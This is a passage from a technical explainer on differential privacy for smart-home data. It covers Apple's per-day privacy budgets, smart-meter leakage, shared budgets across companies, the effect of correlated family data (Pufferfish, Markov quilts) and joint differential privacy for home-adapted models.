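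The link feature wasn't active on the Mac, so the maximum privacy loss there was actually 6 a day. On an iPhone with iOS 10.1.1 it was 14. The software topped up the budget every day and carried over any unused amount, so a device that had sent no emojis for 20 days could later send 20. There was no lifetime limit. At 6 a day, basic composition gives a total of 2,190 after a year. In a test version of iOS 11, the researchers found that Apple had raised the daily allowance by at least 29.

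Apple's defence is that nobody can link the records. They carry no identifier, and Apple says it doesn't store the IP addresses they come from. If Apple can't tell which records came from the same phone, it can't average them. The digital-rights group Access Now called these good protections, but pointed out that Apple's white paper didn't refute the finding that the privacy loss, measured by ε, has no limit in the long run. Both points seem right. The total of 2,190 applies if an observer can link every record, which Apple has tried to avoid being able to do. But local noise was meant to protect users without their having to trust Apple's handling of the data, and over several years they still have to trust it.

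Apple's public overview, in a copy archived in 2022, still gives its limits per day. It says Apple limits contributions because many observations of a single user could in theory reveal that user's activity.

| Feature | ε per contribution | Contributions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard suggestions | 4 | 2 |
| Lookup Hints | 4 | 2 |
| Emojis | 4 | 1 |
| Types of health data used | 2 | 1 |
| Websites that drain the battery | 4 | 2 |
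| Websites that play video automatically | 4 | 2 |

If each limit applies separately, they add up to 38 a day. Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months, and the overview gives no total for any period longer than a day. Apple's later post on its AI features, *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, describes extending the noisy polls from Genmoji to image generation, writing tools and other features, but doesn't mention a limit over time either.

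A Microsoft post cited in Ted's list suggests that the company's standard for private machine learning is ε = 4 for each user's data over six months. That is a much stronger promise than a daily one, though the ten periods in five years still add up to ε = 40 by basic composition.

### What smart meters give away over a day

An electricity meter shows how the loss builds up in an ordinary home. In *DREAM*, Acs and Castelluccia (2012) designed a system in which each meter adds a small share of noise to its reading and encrypts the result, so that the supplier can decrypt only the noisy total for a group of homes. They tested it on 3,000 simulated households of one to five residents, with meters reporting every ten minutes.

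In each ten-minute slot, the scale of the noise equalled the highest consumption of any home in the group, which gives every home an ε of at most 1 for that slot. A day has 144 slots, so the guarantee for a whole day weakens to ε = 144. But most appliances use much less electricity than that maximum and run for only part of the day. Acs and Castelluccia therefore also calculated the privacy loss that each appliance actually caused, by dividing its consumption in each slot by the scale of the noise and adding the results. These are the averages for groups of 100 homes.

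| Appliance | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Kettle | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Lighting | 0.91 | 2.68 | 4.89 |
| Washing machine | 1.23 | 1.96 | 3.07 |
| Tumble dryer | 2.57 | 5.24 | 7.01 |

A day of television use is easy to hide, but a day of light use is not, because people use lights repeatedly. The lights would also reveal that a grandmother gets up at night. Acs and Castelluccia conclude that it may be difficult to hide whether anybody is active in a home, but possible to hide what they are doing.

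They also simulated an attacker who tries to work out from the noisy readings when an appliance was switched on. The attacker already knows that the appliance was used, how much power it draws and when people usually switch it on. For the television, the attacker's guess was off by 2.5 hours on average, compared with 5.4 hours for a random guess. For lighting, the error was 1.7 hours.

These results are less reassuring than a formal guarantee. The losses are averages, and a household with unusual habits can lose far more. Some of the highest values for single households also look too large for the noise described. For lighting, one home's loss in half an hour was 18, although three slots with an ε of at most 1 should give no more than 3. The averages are therefore more useful for comparing appliances than as absolute values. Acs and Castelluccia also followed the households for only one day,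 and a family that turns on the lights every evening incurs the loss again the next day. The simulation also doesn't account for how much one reading helps to predict the next.

### When nobody keeps the account

All of these totals assume that someone records every release, but it is hard to see who would do that in a home with an assistant from one company, a thermostat from another and an electricity meter from a third. Steinke notes that the companies don't have to coordinate for the losses to add up predictably. If each stays within ρ = 0.86 a year for the household, the household's total is at most 2.58. An observer who sees all three companies' releases could then detect the household up to 48% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, while each company can truthfully report a limit of 16%.

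Companies also make unplanned releases. According to Ted's list, Google used additional privacy budget to change how it computed its mobility reports, and never published the exact amount.

Deleting old data gives households only limited protection. A deleted recording can't contribute to new releases, so its total privacy loss stops growing. But the grandmother will make a similar request tomorrow, so even if the maker deletes everything after 30 days and no single recording accumulates much loss, her habit is still in every model. Deletion can also be imperfect. Daly and colleagues describe the expiry of the decryption keys in Google's system as enforced on a best-effort basis.

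The most developed work on sharing a budget comes from advertising. Browser makers are developing a web standard called Attribution, which lets advertisers measure whether people who saw an advert later bought something. The browser stores what the user saw and did, and deducts from a privacy budget on the device before it sends an encrypted report. In the original design, each advertiser had its own budget. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate budgets don't provide the promised privacy, even if the advertisers never exchange information.

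One reason is that what one company learns can change the data that another collects. In their example, a shoe shop and a hat shop use earlier measurements to decide how much to bid for advertising space on a news site. The advert a user sees depends on both bids, so the shoe shop's next measurement also reflects what the hat shop learned. Similarly, an electricity supplier might use its statistics to offer the family a cheap night tariff. The family would then start doing its washing at three in the morning, and the assistant would pick up the sound of the machine.

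Adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets creates another leak. Suppose several companies each ask a first question, and ask a second only if the first answer is high. They are then more likely to reach the shared limit when the true value is high. A new company whose question is refused learns something from the refusal, even though it has used none of its own budget. In both cases the excess privacy loss can grow in proportion to the number of companies.

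Tholoniat and colleagues recommend basing the privacy guarantee on a single budget shared by all companies, and using each company's separate budget only to divide the shared one fairly. But then one company can use up everybody's budget. On the web, a dishonest site can register many domain names and send a visitor through all of them automatically. With the values in one of the paper's examples, 0.5 for each company and 4 in total, eight domains would be enough to use up the shared budget in a single visit.

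Their system prevents this by tying spending to what the user does. It limits how much of the budget any one site can cause to be spent, and how many new sites can start spending after a single click. An attacker then needs many real actions by real users, and extra domain names help little. The draft standard has adopted the method, and the researchers have built it into Firefox's prototype.

A hub in the home could do what the browser does, deducting each report's privacy loss from a single household budget before a device sends it. Manufacturers would have to agree to have their devices check with the hub first. The defence against companies that try to use too much of the budget would also have to rely on something other than clicks, because a thermostat or a meter sends readings all day without anyone clicking on anything.

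Even in the browser, the guarantee covers one device for one period, such as a week, and a new budget starts each period.

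## Why can an observer still learn about a resident when the guarantee holds?

Even if a company adds the right amount of noise and keeps to its privacy budget, a neighbour may still work out from its statistics that the grandmother is ill. Epsilon limits how much the output depends on her data, but not what an observer can conclude about her by combining the output with auxiliary data, meaning what the observer knows from elsewhere. For example, the neighbour can see the hallway light from the street and knows that the four residents catch each other's colds.

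### What holds whatever the observer knows

The limit on the effect of the grandmother's data holds for every observer, because the probabilities in the definition come only from the noise.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) describes a related result about beliefs, which Kasiviswanathan and Smith proved. It compares what an observer would believe after seeing the same published number in two cases, one where the company used the grandmother's data and one where it used a blank record instead. By Bayes' rule, the observer weights each possible dataset by how likely it seemed beforehand times the chance that it would produce the published number. Blanking her record changes each weight by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. The odds of any claim are the total weight of the datasets in which it is true divided by the total weight of the others.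 The odds with and without her data therefore differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε), or 7.4 at ε = 1, whatever auxiliary data the observer has.

Differential privacy does not limit how much an observer's beliefs can change when a statistic is published. Suppose a neighbour has heard that a grandmother gets up at night twice as often as the average person her age. If a survey then reports an average of 1.5 times a night, the neighbour learns that she gets up three times, even if she took no part in the survey. Dwork made this point in the 2006 paper that introduced the term "differential privacy", using the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross as an example. She and Moni Naor proved that no method that publishes useful information can prevent such disclosures for all the outside knowledge an observer might have.

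### A general fact applied to one person

The neighbour can also learn from a less specific finding. Suppose a company uses differential privacy to study 100,000 homes and finds that 50% of older people with a certain heart condition use a light most nights, compared with 10% of those without it. If 5% of older people have the condition, a neighbour who hears this and sees the hallway light most nights should raise their estimate of the chance that the grandmother has it from 5% to 21%.

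The study would have reached almost the same finding if the family had never bought an assistant, so the grandmother could not have prevented the inference by refusing to take part. Tschantz and colleagues give a real example, a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Differential privacy would have limited each participant's effect on the network, but anyone with a person's photograph could still have used the network to predict that person's orientation, whether or not the person was in the study. Someone who wanted to prevent such predictions would have had to persuade many other people not to participate.

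Adding more noise is a poor remedy, because learning such facts is the purpose of the study. The finding that helps the neighbour guess could also help the grandmother's doctor.

### When relatives' data move together

Correlation within a family causes a different problem. Suppose a company counts how many of its customers were ill last week, counting each resident separately, and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 before publishing the total. This gives each resident an ε of 1. An observer knows how many people were ill in every other home and thinks there is a 10% chance that the grandmother was ill.

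If the observer also knows that either all four residents were ill or none was, the family adds either four or zero to the count. The published figure can then be up to e⁴, or 54.6, times as likely if they were ill. At that maximum, odds of 1 to 9 that they were ill become about 6 to 1, and the observer goes from 10% to 86% sure. The limit calculated from one person's ε is 23%. If the family is ill, the observer reaches 86% half the time, because the noise is positive half the time and any positive noise is enough.

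Real illnesses spread less reliably. In the second row of this table, each of the other three residents has a 50% chance of being ill if the grandmother is ill and a 5% chance if she isn't.

| How illness spreads in the family | Odds rise by at most a factor of | A 10% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| Residents fall ill independently | 2.7 | 23% |
| Illness often spreads | 13.6 | 60% |
| All four are ill or none is | 54.6 | 86% |
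| All four or none, but the company leaves out the grandmother's data | 20.1 | 69% |

The guarantee still holds, since under group privacy the four residents together have an ε of 4. But a reader who sees only "ε = 1 per person" would probably expect the result in the first row.

Families also move around together. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic service that publishes how many users are at each location. Two of its four users are in the same place at all four recorded times, so they are probably relatives. If one had been elsewhere, the other would have been too. The service therefore needs twice as much noise to hide where either one is.

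Correlation can also extend far beyond a family. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an extreme example in which a man called Bob has a secret number j, and the database contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. With ε = 0.1, the noise on the patient count has a scale of only 10. An observer who divides the noisy count by 10,000 and rounds the result will almost certainly get Bob's number.

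### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved that every useful method has this weakness, and Machanavajjhala (2012) explains the argument in the lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. A method is useful only if its output reliably distinguishes at least some datasets. For example, a count with Laplace noise of scale 1 still easily distinguishes 500 wakeful homes from 1,000. In a hypothetical world where 500 homes are awake when the grandmother is well and 1,000 when she is ill, that count would reveal the answer to a sensitive question. An observer who could only guess whether she was ill before the release would be almost certain afterwards.

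The same construction works for any useful method, so no useful method is private under every possible distribution of the data. A method that made no assumptions about the distribution would have to give similar outputs for any two datasets, even if everybody is awake in one and nobody is awake in the other. For 1,000 homes and ε = 1, that requires noise with a scale of 1,000, which makes the count useless.

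The grandmother's health would not really keep 500 other homes awake, but Machanavajjhala also gives a more realistic example, in which exact totals are already public. Suppose the totals show that 4 of 14 people have an illness and 4 of the 14 wake at night. A company then publishes noisy counts for the four combinations of ill or well and wakeful or not. Given the totals, any one of the four counts determines the other three, so an observer has four independent estimates of the same number and can halve the noise by averaging them.

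The exact totals limit which datasets are possible. Changing only one person's answer would make a public total wrong, so any two possible datasets differ in at least two people's answers. Differential privacy at ε compares datasets that differ in one person, but the observer can already use the totals to rule out at least one dataset in every such pair.

### Ada and Byron

After 2011, several papers concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes that people's data are independent. Tschantz and colleagues disagree, and give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are deciding whether to join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so his answer would also reveal something about her, and she worries that the guarantee is weaker for them.

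Their reply separates Ada's status, which is whether she has the disease, from her data point, which is what the survey records. Suppose somebody changed her data point from d to d′ and left everything else alone. Then, for any population and any output o,

Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D = d′)].

O is the survey's output and D is Ada's data point. The notation "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that somebody sets the value instead of observing it.

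We can prove the inequality by writing each side as an average over the other people's possible data. Setting Ada's data point by hand doesn't change the probabilities for Byron's, so both averages use the same weights. Differential privacy keeps matching terms on the two sides within a factor of e^ε of each other, so the averages are within that factor too. If an observer instead learns that Ada's data point is d, Byron's is also likely to be d, so the weights differ between the two sides and the proof fails.

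Tschantz and colleagues also prove the converse, that an algorithm satisfying the inequality for every person and every population is differentially private with the same ε. They conclude that differential privacy limits a data point's causal effect on the output, not its association with the output. Changing Ada's genes would change both data points, so it could have an effect of up to 2ε.

In the illness table, leaving out the grandmother's data divides the largest factor by e, from 54.6 to 20.1, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. But an observer who wants to know whether she was ill compares a world with four ill residents to a world with none.

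Both camps accept the same theorems, which show that differential privacy limits what an observer learns about one person if people's data are independent, or if the observer already knows everyone else's. Researchers call the observer in the second case a "strong adversary", which is misleading because an observer who knows less can learn more. Someone who knows only that a family falls ill together can learn a lot about the grandmother, while someone who already knows that the other three residents are ill has nothing left to learn about her from their data.

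### Secrets about you and secrets from you

The remaining disagreement is about what privacy should mean. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Frank McSherry distinguishes "secrets about you" from "secrets from you" and argues that differential privacy protects the second kind. In the grandmother's case, her heart condition is a secret about her, and her recorded requests for a light are secrets from her. McSherry calls protection from all inferences "forgettability" and doubts that it is privacy, because it would stop people from using data and making scientific progress.

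This is convincing for general facts. The study of 100,000 homes barely used the grandmother's data, and no rule about her data could have stopped the neighbour from applying the study's findings to her.

The argument is weaker for relatives, because it relies on each person controlling their own data. In *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016) discuss flu statistics for which whole workplaces or schools decide to take part. They argue that hiding one person's participation is not enough there, because individuals have no say. Similarly, a father may set up devices that record everyone in the home. In a household of four, his decision adds four people's data to the count, so its effect is limited to a factor of e⁴ rather than e.

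Protecting the household as a unit mostly fixes the argument. With a household-level ε of 1, adding or removing the whole family's data changes the odds by at most a factor of e, so the observer's estimate rises from 10% to at most 23%. This works only if illness in the family isn't also correlated with illness in other homes, such as the aunt's. Household-level protection also doesn't help the grandmother if she wants to opt out and her relatives don't.

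Kifer and Machanavajjhala's theorem applies to every useful method, so it is not a reason to prefer another method that also makes no assumptions. Dwork had already conceded in 2006 that "a bad disclosure can still occur". But Kifer and Machanavajjhala's practical warning does apply to homes, where strong correlations are normal and the neighbours know about them.

Tschantz and colleagues think both views are useful, the causal view for one person deciding whether to contribute and the associative view for the participants as a group. A family that wants to know what a neighbour could learn from a published count needs the associative view.

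### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala went on to propose a definition, called Pufferfish, that states its assumptions openly. Whoever uses it has to specify three things:

- the secrets, such as "the grandmother is ill" and "the grandmother is well";
- the pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to tell apart;
- a set Θ of plausible distributions, each describing how the data might have arisen, including how illness spreads.

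A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every distribution θ in Θ, every listed pair of secrets s and s′ that are both possible under θ, and every output w,

Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ].

The dataset X is random here, so the probabilities cover both the noise and the relatives' data. The odds of s against s′ therefore change by at most a factor of e^ε for any observer whose beliefs are in Θ. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which Θ contains every distribution that treats people as independent. If Θ contains every possible distribution, the no-free-lunch theorem applies and the output is useless.

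Song and colleagues work through an example with four people who may infect each other. The chances that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them are ill are 10%, 15%, 50%, 15% and 10%. The researchers compare the distribution of the number ill when one particular person is ill with the distribution when that person is well. Turning one distribution into the other requires shifting probability by at most two cases, so Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε is enough. Group privacy would need a scale of 4/ε, because it covers the possibility that all four people's statuses change together.

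The saving depends on Θ being right. Suppose a company used this noise at ε = 1 for the family in which all four residents are ill or none is. The odds could then rise by a factor of e², and a 10% belief could reach 45% instead of 23%. Song and colleagues prove that small mistakes in Θ do less damage. If, given each secret, an observer's probabilities are within a factor of 1.2 of those under some distribution in Θ, the limit on the odds grows by a factor of at most 1.2², or 1.44.

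Pufferfish also loses general composition, so the combined privacy loss from separate releases can exceed the sum of their individual losses. For example, suppose the only secret is whether the grandmother was up last night, and Θ contains one distribution, in which she and the father were each up with a 50% chance, independently. Publishing whether the two did the same thing reveals nothing about her, and neither does publishing whether the father was up, so each release has an ε of zero. Together, though, they reveal whether she was up. This is a serious drawback for an assistant that its maker retrains every quarter.

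Some Pufferfish mechanisms do compose. Song and colleagues designed one, the Markov quilt mechanism, for data such as a series of nights, in which each night depends mainly on the one before. It adds enough noise to cover the nights near the secret one and subtracts the influence of more distant nights from the privacy budget, ε. Suppose a bad night follows a good one 10% of the time and another bad one 60% of the time, and the secret is the middle night of three. At ε = 10, covering all three nights takes noise with a scale of 3/10 = 0.30. Covering only the middle night, and subtracting 3.6 for the influence of the other two, takes 1/(10 − 3.6) = 0.16. At ε = 1, the mechanism has to cover all three nights, because even one neighbouring night has an influence of 1.8, which exceeds the whole budget. If a company runs the mechanism k times with the same ε and the same options for which nights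 count as nearby, the total is kε.

Other definitions summarise the correlation in a few numbers. The simplest approach in the survey by Zhang and colleagues multiplies the sensitivity by the number of correlated records, which gives 4 for the family. Dependent differential privacy instead weights each of the other three residents by a coefficient between 0 and 1. With coefficients of 0.5, the sensitivity is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. This requires less noise, but if the company underestimates the coefficients, the family gets less protection than it was promised.

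### How much leaks under correlation

Saeidian and colleagues measure the worst case in the central setting using pointwise maximal leakage. This is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can multiply the probability of some value of a record. When records are independent, ε-differential privacy limits this leakage about each record to ε. They prove that when records are correlated, a mechanism with pure differential privacy can leak almost as much as publishing a record with no noise.

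The family example comes close to that. Raising the observer's estimate of the chance of illness from 10% to 86% is a leakage of 2.15, and disclosing the illness outright would be a leakage of 2.30. If ten relatives always fell ill together, the leakage would be within 0.001 of full disclosure. However, the theorem shows only that such databases exist, not how common they are.

Measurements in the local setting are more reassuring. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a noisy report of one fact about a person reveals about another fact. It uses four real datasets covering faces, incomes, heart patients and Australian social services. With an ε of 1 for each fact, the leakage could have been as high as 1, but most values were close to zero.

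The leakage also depended on which attribute was reported. A noisy report about heart disease leaked 0.34 about a patient's cholesterol, so an observer's odds about cholesterol could change by a factor of at most 1.40. A noisy report about cholesterol leaked 0.18 about heart disease, which limits the change to a factor of 1.19.

Jayawardana and colleagues prove that this leakage never exceeds the ε of the reported fact. It also levels off as that ε grows, because even an exact report is only partial evidence. For example, when the reported fact is whether someone in a photograph wears a necklace, the leakage about their sex stops rising once ε passes 6 and is at most about 2.4.

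The same calculation works for the grandmother's light. An exact report that she uses it most nights multiplies the odds of the heart condition by 5, which raised the neighbour's estimate from 5% to 21%. If the hallway device reports the habit once, using randomised response at ε = 1, a "yes" multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and raises the chance to 7.7%. Local noise limits what the company can infer about her, but it doesn't affect what a neighbour can infer from seeing the light.

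A company can't rely on ordinary correlation measures to predict the leakage. Normalised mutual information is a standard measure of how much one fact reveals about another, but among pairs of facts that scored 0.5 on it, the leakage varied by about 0.6. Such measures describe the average case and are the same in both directions, while leakage depends on the worst case and on the direction. This is a problem for methods that use Pearson correlation to set the noise, including one in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

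These results are consistent with the ones for the central setting. Jayawardana and colleagues mostly measured pairs of facts about one person, and such pairs are often only loosely related. Four people who live together and have the same cold can have nearly identical data, and each of their reports adds to the leakage. No experiment in either paper used data from whole households, so the typical size of the effect in a home is still unknown.

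### When one resident opts out

If the grandmother opts out and the father doesn't, his data can still reveal something about her. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (Maßny, Bitar and colleagues, 2025) studies how much other people can share in this situation. Its mechanisms either release a record or withhold it, without adding noise.

Their two-person example fits the family well. Suppose the father has a 50% chance of being ill if the grandmother is ill, and a 25% chance if she is well. Revealing that he is ill changes the odds of her illness by a factor of 2, and revealing that he is well changes them by a factor of 1.5. At ε = 0.5 the odds may change by a factor of at most 1.65, so a fixed rule that ignores what his record contains must always withhold the record.

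A better rule depends on what is in the record. It always withholds "ill" and usually releases "well". If it released "well" every time, a missing record would prove that the father was ill. Withholding one "well" in eight is enough. The company can then release his record 58% of the time, or 29% of the two people's records on average, compared with none under the fixed rule.

A person's choice of privacy setting can reveal information about them. In *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) consider systems in which each person chooses their own ε. The usual definition for such systems compares datasets in which a person's data change but their chosen ε stays the same, so it doesn't protect the choice. If half of ill residents and only 5% of healthy ones chose the strictest setting, learning that the grandmother had chosen it would raise an observer's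 estimate of the chance that she was ill from 10% to 53%.

Their alternative compares datasets with and without a person's data and setting. Unlike Pufferfish, it doesn't require the company to know how settings and data are correlated. An existing method satisfies this definition. It keeps each person's data with a probability that depends on their setting, then applies ordinary differential privacy to the sample. This protects the link between a resident's illness and her own setting, but not the link between her illness and her relatives' illnesses.

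Deleting data raises the same difficulty. In *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026) argue that removing only the requested record is often not enough, and work out how much of the remaining data a company can keep. For a series of yes-or-no records in which each depends only on the one before, the best rule withholds some or all of the records in an unbroken run after the deleted one and releases everything beyond that run.

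Suppose the grandmother deletes the record of one night, and her nights follow the pattern in the Markov quilt example. If she slept badly the next night, that would multiply the odds that the deleted night was bad by 6. The factor falls to 2.7 for a bad night two nights later, 1.7 after three and 1.3 after four. At ε = 0.5, the company could keep the records of every night from the fourth onwards. If she slept well on the third night, it could keep that record too in about 90% of cases. To apply the rule, the company would first need to know how her bad nights tend to follow one another.

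## Can a model that learns from one home keep its residents' secrets from each other?

The people who use a home-adapted model are also the people whose habits it has learned. Suppose the hallway device learns the grandmother's routine and starts turning the light on at three every morning. She finds this helpful, but if the father sees the light come on, he can guess that someone in the house sleeps badly. Differential privacy can't hide the routine from him and still let the device learn it reliably.

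### Why adapting to a home conflicts with hiding it

Let D be the family's data, which contain the routine, and D′ the data the home would have produced if everybody slept through. If the unit of privacy is the household and the model learns from only one household, these datasets are neighbours, as are any two histories the home could have had. Let S be the set of models that turn the light on at three. Suppose training produces such a model with probability 0.9 when the routine exists. It then misses the routine with probability 0.1, and the definition limits misses too:

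Pr[M(D′) ∉ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∉ S] = 2.718 × 0.1 = 0.27.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the model must therefore "learn" the routine with probability at least 0.73 in a home where nobody gets up. The light would come on needlessly in almost three quarters of such homes. A realistic δ makes almost no difference.

A model that is equally accurate in both kinds of home can be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 1. Accuracy of 90% requires an ε of 2.2, and 99% requires 4.6. When an observer who was undecided about the routine sees what the model does, their confidence rises to the model's accuracy. Homes have many routines, and if the maker divides an ε of 1 equally among twenty of them, the model can be right about each one at most 51% of the time.

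Making each resident the unit doesn't help if only the grandmother gets up, because changing her data alone adds or removes the routine. But it does let the model learn what the residents do together. For example, the device could count how many of the four usually eat at seven, add Laplace noise with a scale of 1, and learn the routine if the result is above 2.4. The table compares these cases with a pool of a million homes, all at ε = 1.

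| Who has the routine | Unit of privacy | Learned if it exists | Learned if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only home in the data | Household | 90% | At least 73% |
| The grandmother, in a home of four | Resident | 90% | At least 73% |
| All four residents | Resident | 90% | 5% |
| 10,000 homes in a million | Household | Almost always | Almost never |

A pooled model can be useful without depending much on any one home. A home-adapted model is useful because it depends on its home.

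### Hiding one minute instead of the whole home

A company can get much more accurate results from one home if it hides something smaller than the household. Song and colleagues tried this on about two years of minute-by-minute electricity readings from one household near Vancouver. They divided the roughly one million readings into 51 power levels, each 200 watts wide, and published the share of time the home spent at each level. They measured error by adding up the 51 differences between the published and true shares.

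Treating all the readings as one group gave an error of 102.9 at ε = 1, which is useless because two sets of true shares can differ by at most 2. Changing every reading could move the shares by that much, so each share needs Laplace noise with a scale of 2, and the 51 errors add up to about 102. The Markov quilt mechanism had an error of 0.019.

The mechanism works here as it did for the grandmother's run of nights. For each minute, it calculates the noise needed to cover a window of surrounding readings, after subtracting from ε the minute's influence on the readings outside the window. That influence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the minute's reading could change the probability of the readings just beyond the window's ends. A wider window has more readings to cover but leaves less influence outside it, so the mechanism searches for the window that needs the least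 noise. It repeats the search for every minute and adds the largest amount of noise that any minute needs. An error of 0.019 corresponds to covering about three hours of readings instead of two years.

This is a Pufferfish guarantee, so it depends on assumptions about the data. Song and colleagues assumed that each reading depends only on the one before. In real homes, power use also depends on the time of day, and an observer may know that the family boils a kettle at seven every morning. In this experiment, they also assumed a single known pattern of changes between power levels, which they estimated from the household's own readings without adding noise. The amount of noise therefore depends on private data in a way that the guarantee doesn't cover.

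Even if the assumptions hold, the mechanism hides only the power level in any one minute. Each published share is off by about 0.04 percentage points on average. If the grandmother ran a heater for an hour every night, about 4% of the readings would move to a higher level. That shift is about a hundred times the typical error, so her habit would be easy to see.

Shorter records give less accurate results. Song and colleagues also used a week of activity data from each of 16 older women, covering four activities, including standing still. The average error for one woman was 0.17 with the Markov quilt mechanism and 1.79 with the group method.

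### Learning from the traffic of two homes

A home router can sort internet traffic into categories, which helps with fault-finding and parental controls. In *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification*, Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar (2026) trained a model to do this on 1.62 million flows from two homes, whose routers each recorded for about twelve days. A flow is a summary of one connection, including its duration and the number and size of its packets. The researchers then simulated federated learning between the homes on one computer, both without noise and with DP-SGD at an ε of 8 per flow.

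Accuracy here is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most flows in a category and raises few false alarms. The mean over all categories and both homes was 0.596 without noise and 0.503 with it. With noise, the model almost stopped recognising two of the rarer categories in the smaller home.

| Category | Share of the smaller home's flows | F1 without noise | F1 with noise |
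|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 54.4% | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| Network | 41.1% | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| Collaborative | 2.3% | 0.132 | 0.074 |
| Social network | 1.1% | 0.247 | 0.007 |
| System | 0.7% | 0.666 | 0.332 |
| Media | 0.5% | 0.163 | 0.021 |

Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar tested only one setting of DP-SGD and didn't tune it, so better training might hurt performance less. In the larger home, the score for media traffic actually rose from 0.466 to 0.626.

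Membership inference attacks against the model trained with noise did about as well as guessing. But they did no better against the model trained without noise, so the result is not evidence that the noise protected anyone.

The guarantee gives a resident little assurance, because one person produces so many flows. The larger home's data contain about 4,000 flows a day for each device address. By group privacy, an ε of 8 for one flow becomes 800 for a hundred flows and tens of thousands for a device's daily traffic. The guarantee could hide a single connection, but it puts no useful limit on what the model reveals about what the teenager does in the evenings.

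Differential privacy covers only the data used in training. The finished model runs on the router and labels new traffic as it passes through. A parent who uses the model for parental controls can see that their teenager is on a social network at midnight, however much noise was added during training.

In another variant, the guarantee covered each home's entire dataset, also at ε = 8, and the mean F1 was 0.416. That score came from models that each home had adapted using its own data, and the guarantee did not cover these local models.

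### A noisy shared part and an exact local part

Other researchers divide models in a similar way. They add noise when learning what homes have in common, then let each home learn the rest without noise from its own data.

Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, give each user a model with parameters Uv. U is a large table of numbers that everyone shares, and v is a short list for one user. In a home assistant, U might describe the main ways in which homes differ, such as how late people go to bed, and v would record where the family falls on each. Training works like this:

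1. The server sends the current U to every home.
2. Each home fits v to one batch of its data, then uses another batch to compute a gradient for U.
3. The server clips the gradients, averages them, adds Gaussian noise and updates U.
4. After the last round, each home fits its final v, without noise, to data it had set aside.

In the analysis of this method, the error from the noise falls with the square of the number of users, so ten times as many homes would reduce it a hundredfold.

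Ozkara, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *A Generative Framework for Personalized Learning and Estimation*, study a simpler way to combine the two parts:

personal estimate = a × the home's own average + (1 − a) × the noisy average for all homes.

The weight a grows as the home collects more data. Suppose the average preferred brightness for a night light is 40% across all homes, but the grandmother's requests average 20%. The standard deviation is 10 percentage points for preferences between homes and 20 points for requests within a home. If we ignore the small noise in the average for all homes, a is 0.5 after four requests, so the device sets the light to 30%. After 36 requests, a is 0.9 and the setting is 22%.

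The noise protects the family's contribution to the 40%, but it doesn't protect the 22%. Anyone who knows the weight and the overall average can calculate that the grandmother's requests average (22 − 0.1 × 40) / 0.9 = 20%.

### Joint differential privacy

The formal guarantee for this arrangement is joint differential privacy. Let D and D′ differ only in the data of home i, and let M₋ᵢ be the models that all the other homes receive. The guarantee requires that, for every set S,

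Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Jointly Private Convex Programming*, a 2014 paper, explains that joint differential privacy weakens ordinary differential privacy only by letting a participant's own output depend freely on their own data. The guarantee doesn't limit how much the family's model depends on the family's data, so the model can learn the grandmother's routine perfectly. The other homes can't learn much about her routine, even if they all combine their models.

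A company can protect a family's data in the models other homes receive by using the billboard model. The server publishes a differentially private result, as if on a billboard, and each home combines it with its own data to produce its own model. Changing the family's data doesn't change the other homes' data, so their models depend on the family's data only through the published result. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so the guarantee for the published result also covers those models.

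A billboard can require more noise than joint differential privacy needs. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) gives an example in which each person needs the answer to only one of many questions. Sending each person a separate noisy answer would be enough, but a billboard has to answer all the questions, and the noise grows with the number of questions.

*Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) calls joint differential privacy "an extremely strong privacy guarantee". That is a fair description of the privacy it gives one home from another. But the paper assumes that users never share their local results, and residents of one home share theirs all the time. The maker can also see the local part of the model if it stores that part in its cloud.

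*Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) considers data owners that each have several users. Users with the same owner can learn from each other's data without noise, and the privacy guarantee protects them only from users with other owners. If each household is an owner, the grandmother has a formal guarantee against people in other households but none against the father.

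### What residents want to know about each other

For many people, the observers who matter most live in the same home. LERSSE, a security research group at the University of British Columbia, summarises interviews with 26 users of shared smart speakers in 21 households. The users worried mainly that housemates would access their personal information and that people who weren't meant to use the device would misuse it.

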